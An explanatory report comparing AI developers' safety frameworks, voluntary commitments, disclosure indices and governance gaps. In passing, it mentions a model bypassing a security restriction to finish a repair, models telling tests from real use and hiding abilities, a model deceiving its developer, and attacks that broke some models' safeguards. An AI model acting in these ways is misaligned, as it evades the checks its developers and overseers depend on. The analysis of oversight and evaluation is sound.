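# How AI developers differ in safety protocols and public disclosure, and the governance gaps this leaves

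## What do AI developers decide for themselves about safety and disclosure?

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can write text and code, answer questions on most subjects and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A deployer builds a product on a model that someone else has trained, as a bank normally does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

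AI developers decide for themselves much of how they test, protect and monitor their models, and much of what they tell the public. The European Union, California and a few other jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law. Most were still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, with advisers nominated by over thirty countries and international bodies.

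Developers try to prevent two main kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which a person gets a model's help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is harmful action that the model takes unprompted, as when a model told to repair a program bypasses a security restriction that blocks the repair. Bengio and colleagues classify these as malicious use and malfunctions. The two need different remedies. Closing an account stops a criminal customer, but not a model that misbehaves while working for the developer's own engineers.

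### From training to release, and after

A developer about to train a new frontier model may already have published a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is reached when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks these policies, quotes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some companies add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if protections fall short of the risk. Where the law sets no requirements, the developer decides whether to have a framework, where to put the thresholds and what should happen when a model reaches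 one.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, so the developer has to decide how heavily to guard them from thieves and its own staff. It also decides what to leave out of the training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, call removing harmful material promising but hard to do completely, because the datasets are so large. Removing it can also weaken abilities the developer wants to sell, such as writing code, because the same abilities can help an attacker. Outsiders normally learn about these decisions only when the model is released, if at all.

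The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, often before public release and sometimes without one. Engineers may have it write code or run experiments. The company decides who may use the model, which systems it can reach, whether anyone logs and reads what it does, and whether to test for dangerous abilities before internal use begins or later. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, not after it. Outsiders might learn about this stage from a risk report, a periodic assessment of the risk from a developer's models and protections as a whole, but not every developer publishes one.

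The central test before release is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If they ask a question only once, in plain words, and the model has been trained to refuse such questions, they measure its refusal and not its ability. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that the results of such attack exercises can change with the make-up of the team, the number of attempts and the tools the model can use. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. The developer decides which dangers to test for, how much time to spend, and which outsiders, if any, may take part. The public learns about the tests from the system card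 (some developers call it a model card), which is released with the model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides how much of the method to include.

When developers release a model, they choose its safeguards, which are measures that prevent or detect harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and restricting access. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to the *Second Key Update*. In these cases the threshold system worked roughly as intended and erred on the side of caution.

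A developer can also limit a model to selected customers. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, when the company released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. A government can therefore override a developer's release decision, though in this case it intervened only after the release. A developer can instead release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can then run and alter the model themselves, and the developer cannot filter their requests or close their accounts.

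After release, the developer decides what to log, how closely to monitor use, when to ban a user and whom to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they have caught. Frontier AI laws in California and New York require developers to report the gravest events, called critical safety incidents, to the state. The laws count four kinds: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many other problems with a model would not fit any of these categories.

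### Three kinds of governance gap

A governance gap exists when nobody requires a safety practice, when nobody outside the developer can check it, or when it differs between developers so that risk moves to the one with the weakest practice.

A developer might give its engineers a new model on the day training ends and run the cyberattack tests a month later. The model would then have access to the company's servers for a month before those tests. If no law in the developer's country requires the tests to come first, the developer breaks no rule by doing this.

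Another developer writes in its system card that biologists tried for two weeks to get dangerous help from the model and failed. It does not publish the questions, the biologists' instructions or the version of the model they tested. The statement may be true, but without these details nobody outside the developer can check whether the test was careful.

Suppose a developer catches a customer writing ransomware and closes the account. The next day, the customer finishes the ransomware using a model from a competitor that does not monitor accounts. The first developer did its job, but the customer still succeeded because the two companies differ in whether they monitor accounts.

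Developers have good reasons for some of these gaps. A full account of a weapons test might help an attacker, and a description of how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them. Differences between companies can also be useful while nobody knows what works best. Bengio and colleagues observe in the *Second Key Update* that the variety of frameworks makes coordination harder but may reveal which approaches are most effective.

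### The White House commitments and how companies kept them

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to address society's greatest challenges. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple the following July, bringing the total to sixteen.

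On the day the White House announced the commitments, the Associated Press reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did some of this checking from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met them, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

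Companies scored highest on content provenance, the marking of AI-generated material, with 92%. That figure is inflated because the commitment concerned sound and images, and the half of the companies that made no models producing either passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the score for any other commitment.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is arithmetically possible with eleven zeros and no full marks.) A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of security, though a company may still have had measures it didn't publish. Except in their commitment to public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and some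 of them hardly develop models of their own. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three weight-security indicators, so it was possible to disclose some information safely.

Companies also scored poorly on sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that indicator, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. By contrast, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models.

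The *Second Key Update*, by Bengio and colleagues, repeats the main result that companies had kept their promises on content provenance best and those on model-weight security worst. It cites the study by Wang and colleagues for this, so the two findings are not independent. An earlier inquiry by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues describe, offers some separate support. A year after the pledges, the magazine questioned the seven original signatories, and six replied. It found progress on attack testing and watermarking, but less on information sharing and on reporting by outsiders.

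### The Seoul commitments and the missing frameworks

The next round of commitments was international and more specific. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine had also signed the earlier White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and in extreme cases the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

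The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives signatories considerable discretion. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models trail the leaders could argue that the commitments don't yet apply to it, though this is an inference from the wording.

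Four more companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to twenty: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA. In December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

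The evidence from 2026 does not give a new total, but it shows little change among the Seoul signatories without a published safety framework. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, Mistral and Zhipu (by then renamed Z.ai) still had not published one. The institute did not grade the other four, so this report relies on METR's December 2025 list for them. Two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed the Seoul commitments and had no published framework either. China has its own voluntary scheme, under which seventeen companies made safety pledges in December 2024.

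Companies that have published safety frameworks continue to revise them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from the end of June, while Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. METR's index of published policies lists five versions of Anthropic's since February 2026, numbered 3.0 to 3.4. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that lawmakers have started to base reporting duties on these documents.

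Checking that a company follows its safety framework is much harder than checking that the framework exists. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Its listing for Anthropic is based on the company's own answer to a survey. In their review for the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance, because most frameworks were new, companies had published little about how they applied them, and there was no standard external audit.

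## How far apart are developers, and how is that measured?

With no standard audit to rely on, outsiders compare developers mostly by reading what the companies publish and scoring it. Two indices cover whole companies in this way. For the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades how responsibly each company develops and releases its models. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers count how much each company makes public. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model, and here it includes image generators.)

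Scores vary widely in both. In the first, the best company scored 2.66 out of 4.3 and the worst 0.33. In the second, the best scored 95 out of 100 and the worst 14. The meaning of these gaps depends on how the scores are produced.

### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute brings out its index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) concerns the tests a company ran on its flagship model, and whether outsiders took part.
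- Current harms (9) takes in safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, known incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) uses indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents.
- Existential safety (4) is about plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
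- Information sharing (10) ranges from publishing a chatbot's built-in instructions to the company's stance on AI laws.

The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, then read the evidence. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other.

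Letter grades convert to numbers on the usual American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for a plus or minus. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades in that domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
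|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
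| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta trails Google DeepMind by more than third place trails first. Timing also limits the comparison. xAI released its current framework too late for the reviewers to consider, and before the index came out in July, OpenAI had already previewed the successor to the model they graded.

### What the letters hide

Anthropic's score is 2.66, but its six published letter grades average 2.55. The grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Averaging the grades this way gives too low a score for all nine companies, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai.

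Rounding to the nearest letter would normally produce errors in both directions. The pattern fits rounding down, in which an average gets the highest letter it has fully reached, so 2.69 still counts as a C+. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 also fits rounding down, since it is 0.02 short of a C+ and the Future of Life Institute lists it as a C in its table, though as a C+ in the text.

OpenAI's apparent decline from a C+ in the previous edition to a C depends on two hundredths of a point and a rounding rule. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, although the institute stresses that no company scored above a C+. The F hides the widest range of scores, from zero to just under 0.7. Alibaba would rank above Z.ai going by the letters, with 0.68 against 0.57, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 on the full scores, which is far too little to be meaningful.

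Readers also can't see how the reviewers arrived at their grades. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, not every reviewer graded every domain, and individual grades are confidential. One reviewer may judge risk assessment mainly by whether outsiders tested the model, and another by the quality of the company's own tests. A C+ could mean that every reviewer gave a C+, or that half gave a B+ and half a D+.

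This freedom is defensible, because if every indicator counted the same, a missing reward scheme for people who report flaws would weigh as much as a missing test for biological weapons. But it also lets reviewers hold one company to a standard that they don't apply to others. Military use became an indicator in this edition. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all pursue defence work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. Comparisons over time are even less reliable, because the panel gained a member and the current-harms domain gained two indicators after the winter edition.

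The domains, by contrast, have fixed weights of one sixth each, so we can test how much the weights matter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta remain the top four, in that order, whichever single domain is left out. The lower ranks are less stable. Without the current harms domain, xAI's letter grades would put it fifth instead of seventh.

### An index from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral observer. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. In its summary of the index, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and press coverage such as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) helps it do so.

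Some of the indicators reflect the Future of Life Institute's own interests. One of the ten for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could be open about everything it does and still oppose such a ban. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the total, although the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it.

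However, the institute publishes its evidence and method and leaves the grading to outsiders. Its priorities also seem to affect the developers' grades more than their ranking. Leaving out the existential safety category would raise the average of Anthropic's letter grades from 2.55 to 2.80, but the top four developers would keep their places.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) relied less on judgment in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point if the company disclosed enough and zero if it did not. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300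 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct or add to its results, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. The AI companies Writer and AI21 Labs followed with 72 and 66, ahead of Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14. The mean was 40.69, but it would be just under 30 without the top three. All three sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers have more use for details about a model because they take on some of its risks when they build on it.

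Yes-or-no scoring makes it easier to see where a score comes from, but it gives very different disclosures equal weight. A company gets one point for stating how much water it used in training, the same as for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results. It could raise its score considerably without revealing anything about safety.

The index is meant to be annual, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so its latest scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

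### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, reports that the mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but cautions that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 had been reworked, and only nine stayed the same. The team also deliberately made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could earn a point by saying its model could do "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

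Much of the fall, however, comes from a change in which companies the team scored, not from the indicators. Going by the changes Wan and colleagues report, the nine companies in both editions lost only about six points on average. The other eleven or so points come from companies joining and leaving. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

Even the six points have several causes. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public material. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. A company can use its report to disclose things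 it had never published, though companies that decline may well be more secretive to begin with. Some of Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 may be because it didn't write its own report. Its flagship had also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, which lowered its score.

Harder indicators can't explain all of the remaining drop, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72 on the same revised list. Some developers also disclosed less. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Measuring the revision's exact effect would require scoring the same documents on both lists. The 17-point drop clearly overstates the decline in transparency, but several large developers did become less open.

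### Where the two rankings agree

Eight of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded appear in both indices. The ninth, Z.ai, is missing from the transparency index because it did not respond when its researchers contacted the company.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Rank of eight | Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Rank of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
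| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the split between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and the other five companies. Among those five alone, the correlation is 0.2. These figures are rough because there are so few companies, but they support dividing the companies into two groups much better than they support saying which company is sixth and which is seventh.

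DeepSeek's standing changes the most from one measure to another. It earned points for transparency by publishing a fair amount about how it built its model, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost nothing on testing for severe risks.

The agreement is also less impressive than it would be if the two measurements were independent. Both teams read many of the same company documents and give credit for some of the same things, such as a published whistleblowing policy. Both also reward companies for cooperating with the scorers. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey are the top five in its ranking. Perhaps open companies are more willing to answer, but a company that answers can also supply evidence that nobody would otherwise find.

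### Disclosure is not conduct

A system card can show that a company reports having run a test, but not that the company ran it well, or at all. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, a subject they rarely publish enough about.

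Disclosure can also improve while conduct stays the same. The earlier study of the White House commitments found no public evidence that 11 of 16 companies secured their model weights. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies, a partly different group, disclosed measures to protect them. They attributed the difference partly to their own index, which had prompted companies to publish more. Some of those companies may have had the measures in place for years.

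IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index by a wide margin, but it measures how much IBM discloses, not how safe its models are. On METR's December 2025 list, IBM had no framework for severe risks. That isn't necessarily negligent, because IBM told the researchers that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a small model may not be capable of severe harm.

A developer's decision not to disclose something is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons for withholding some information. It argued that details about training data could help someone poison the data, and that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. These concerns are plausible, but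 a company could cite them whether it had good practices or something to hide. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits also give developers an incentive to say little about their training data.

IBM's example supports the researchers' point that companies can choose to be open, but a company at the frontier has more to lose than IBM does by revealing its methods.

The Future of Life Institute's index usually marks companies down for not disclosing information. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai got an F for risk assessment because they had published little or nothing for the reviewers to assess. The lack of good public evidence of testing is a serious failing in itself, but it doesn't prove that the companies did no testing. In the current harms domain, which takes benchmark results and known incidents into account, Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C-, well above Meta's D-. That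 domain comes closer to measuring conduct, although one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

### Companies under Chinese rules

Chinese companies' lack of public documents may partly reflect a different regulatory system. China requires AI services to file information about their algorithms with the authorities and to pass a security assessment before release. Companies that break the rules risk fines or suspension. These developers have less reason to make voluntary public promises, and the authorities may know things about them that foreign researchers do not. The Future of Life Institute summarized these rules for its reviewers so they could take them into account.

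The transparency index has a similar problem. Wan and colleagues all worked in the United States, and they concede that some of their indicators may assume a Western model of oversight. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the team missed something.

According to the institute's own summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. Filing duties might explain, for example, why a company publishes little about how it controls political content, but not why it publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

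### Testing the models instead

Researchers can avoid relying on company documents by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would score highest. The testers run open-weight models without added safety filters, as a determined attacker could. The results are direct evidence of how models respond to these requests, but not of how a developer guards its weights or supervises models used by its own staff. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which build models themselves.

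Such tests can contradict the impression that grades give. When the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the attacks, while those of Google's and xAI's did not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, based partly on the model that failed. The two results are compatible, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still protect it badly.

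In the transparency index, companies with an open-weight flagship model averaged 50 points and the others 35. But open-weight models did worst in a tracker of how models behave when they act autonomously (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). The two comparisons cover different models and are about a year apart, so they don't show that openness makes models behave badly. Still, they make it risky to treat a high disclosure score as a sign of a safe model.

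## What do published safety frameworks commit developers to, and how have they changed?

Developers make most of their public promises about severe risks in their safety frameworks, and most of those promises depend on model test results. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI think a framework should measure both how dangerous a model has become and how well the protections work. Once the danger reached a set level, the protections would have to reach a set level too, and a developer that couldn't manage this would pause until it could. No published framework defines its requirements that exactly.

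### The parts of a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Thresholds are difficult to word because developers have to write them for abilities that no model has yet. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

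Anthropic's threshold for AI research was harder to interpret. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. According to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed at which AI improves or just the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the speed of improvement. That is probably the higher bar, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't automatically increase when researchers become more productive.

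Frameworks may also commit developers to testing at set intervals. Anthropic originally promised to test its models every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and counting its best attempt. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The weak elicitation was more serious than the delay, although Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much.

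Security promises are meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standards are the protections it prepared for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. The security standard had always excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and any staff member compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not link it to the release, but the timing suggests that the company was reducing the promise to what it could deliver.

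The table compares five frameworks as they stood in autumn 2025 and gives the main changes by December 2026.

| Developer | Framework in autumn 2025 | Risks with thresholds | If protections fall short | Later or reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Restrict the model, and pause training if necessary | Version 3.0 and later revisions; no more duty to pause alone |
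| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No release at High; no further development at Critical | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | No release until an internal body accepts the case that the risk is acceptable | Outside reviewers report a weaker or abandoned pause commitment |
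| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | No release at High; stop development at Critical | Advanced AI Scaling Framework; reviewers report the same as for Google DeepMind |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | No release unless the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | New framework in June 2026 |

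xAI's condition was of a different kind from the rest. It limited how often the finished model may answer dangerous requests, while the other four companies started from what a model is able to do. An answer rate is easy to measure, and outsiders can repeat the test. But it depends heavily on the choice of requests. A model that refuses 19 of 20 plainly worded questions may answer all 20 once an attacker has rephrased them.

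Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published framework in June 2026. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral defended its approach by saying that its models are open-weight, so businesses can build in the controls they need and independent researchers can examine the models. This is a reasonable argument about who should choose a product's safeguards, but it isn't a reason to skip testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Open-weight developers arguably need that testing more than their competitors do, because they can't withdraw a model once they have released it.

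### The same test result under different frameworks

In mid-2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks would have required different responses to the same test result. For example, tests could have shown that a new model would greatly speed up a moderately resourced state's biological weapons programme, but would help only with known pathogens and would still need people to do the laboratory work.

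Anthropic had added a threshold for this case in March 2025, which required it to go beyond ASL-3 if a model could substantially help such a programme. OpenAI classed a model as Critical for biology if it enabled an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The model in the example does neither. If it also helps novices make known weapons, it would be rated High, and OpenAI could have released it with the kind of safeguards it already used for other High models. Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before releasing it.

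Meta's strictest rule required it to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, meaning that the attack would not be possible with other available tools. The rule would therefore not have applied if a competitor had already released an equally helpful model. OpenAI compared the help that a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when competitors release new models.

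Thresholds can also change within one company. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. Two Anthropic models with identical results, one tested in April and the other in June, could therefore differ in whether they meet the threshold.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

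Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve companies' frameworks against them. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two criteria and another scored 20% and 60%, their averages would be 45% and 40%, but a company that matched the better score on each criterion would average 70%. Every promise that counts towards the 51% has already been published by at least one developer, so it is hard to argue that such promises are impractical.

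Companies could improve their risk governance a great deal by copying one another. A company that combined the best existing practices would score 75% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, while the median company scored 20%. The possible gain is smaller for risk analysis and evaluation, where the combined score was only 28% and the median 17%. Copying would also help much less with defining how much risk is acceptable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

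Stelling and colleagues found much of the language discretionary. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Such a promise is almost impossible to break. Companies now also have a legal reason to prefer this wording, because California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation.

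The percentages measure what developers have promised, not whether they keep those promises, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't show how safe it is compared with an airline. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgment. They consider low scores natural in such a young field.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators, gave Anthropic's framework a B-, which sounds far better than 34%. Part of the difference may be that they reviewed a later version, but it mostly reflects whether a framework is judged by the standards of a nuclear power station or by what one can reasonably expect of an AI company today.

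Stelling and colleagues report that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat when a company publishes no log of its changes. Anthropic publishes a log and marked-up copies of most revisions, so its retreats are easier to find than those of companies that replace one document with another. This may be one reason critics discuss them so much.

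### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a way to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

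The idea behind this is sensible. Filters against biological misuse also block some legitimate biologists. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's unfiltered model, the filters still inconvenience those biologists but no longer do much to stop an attacker.

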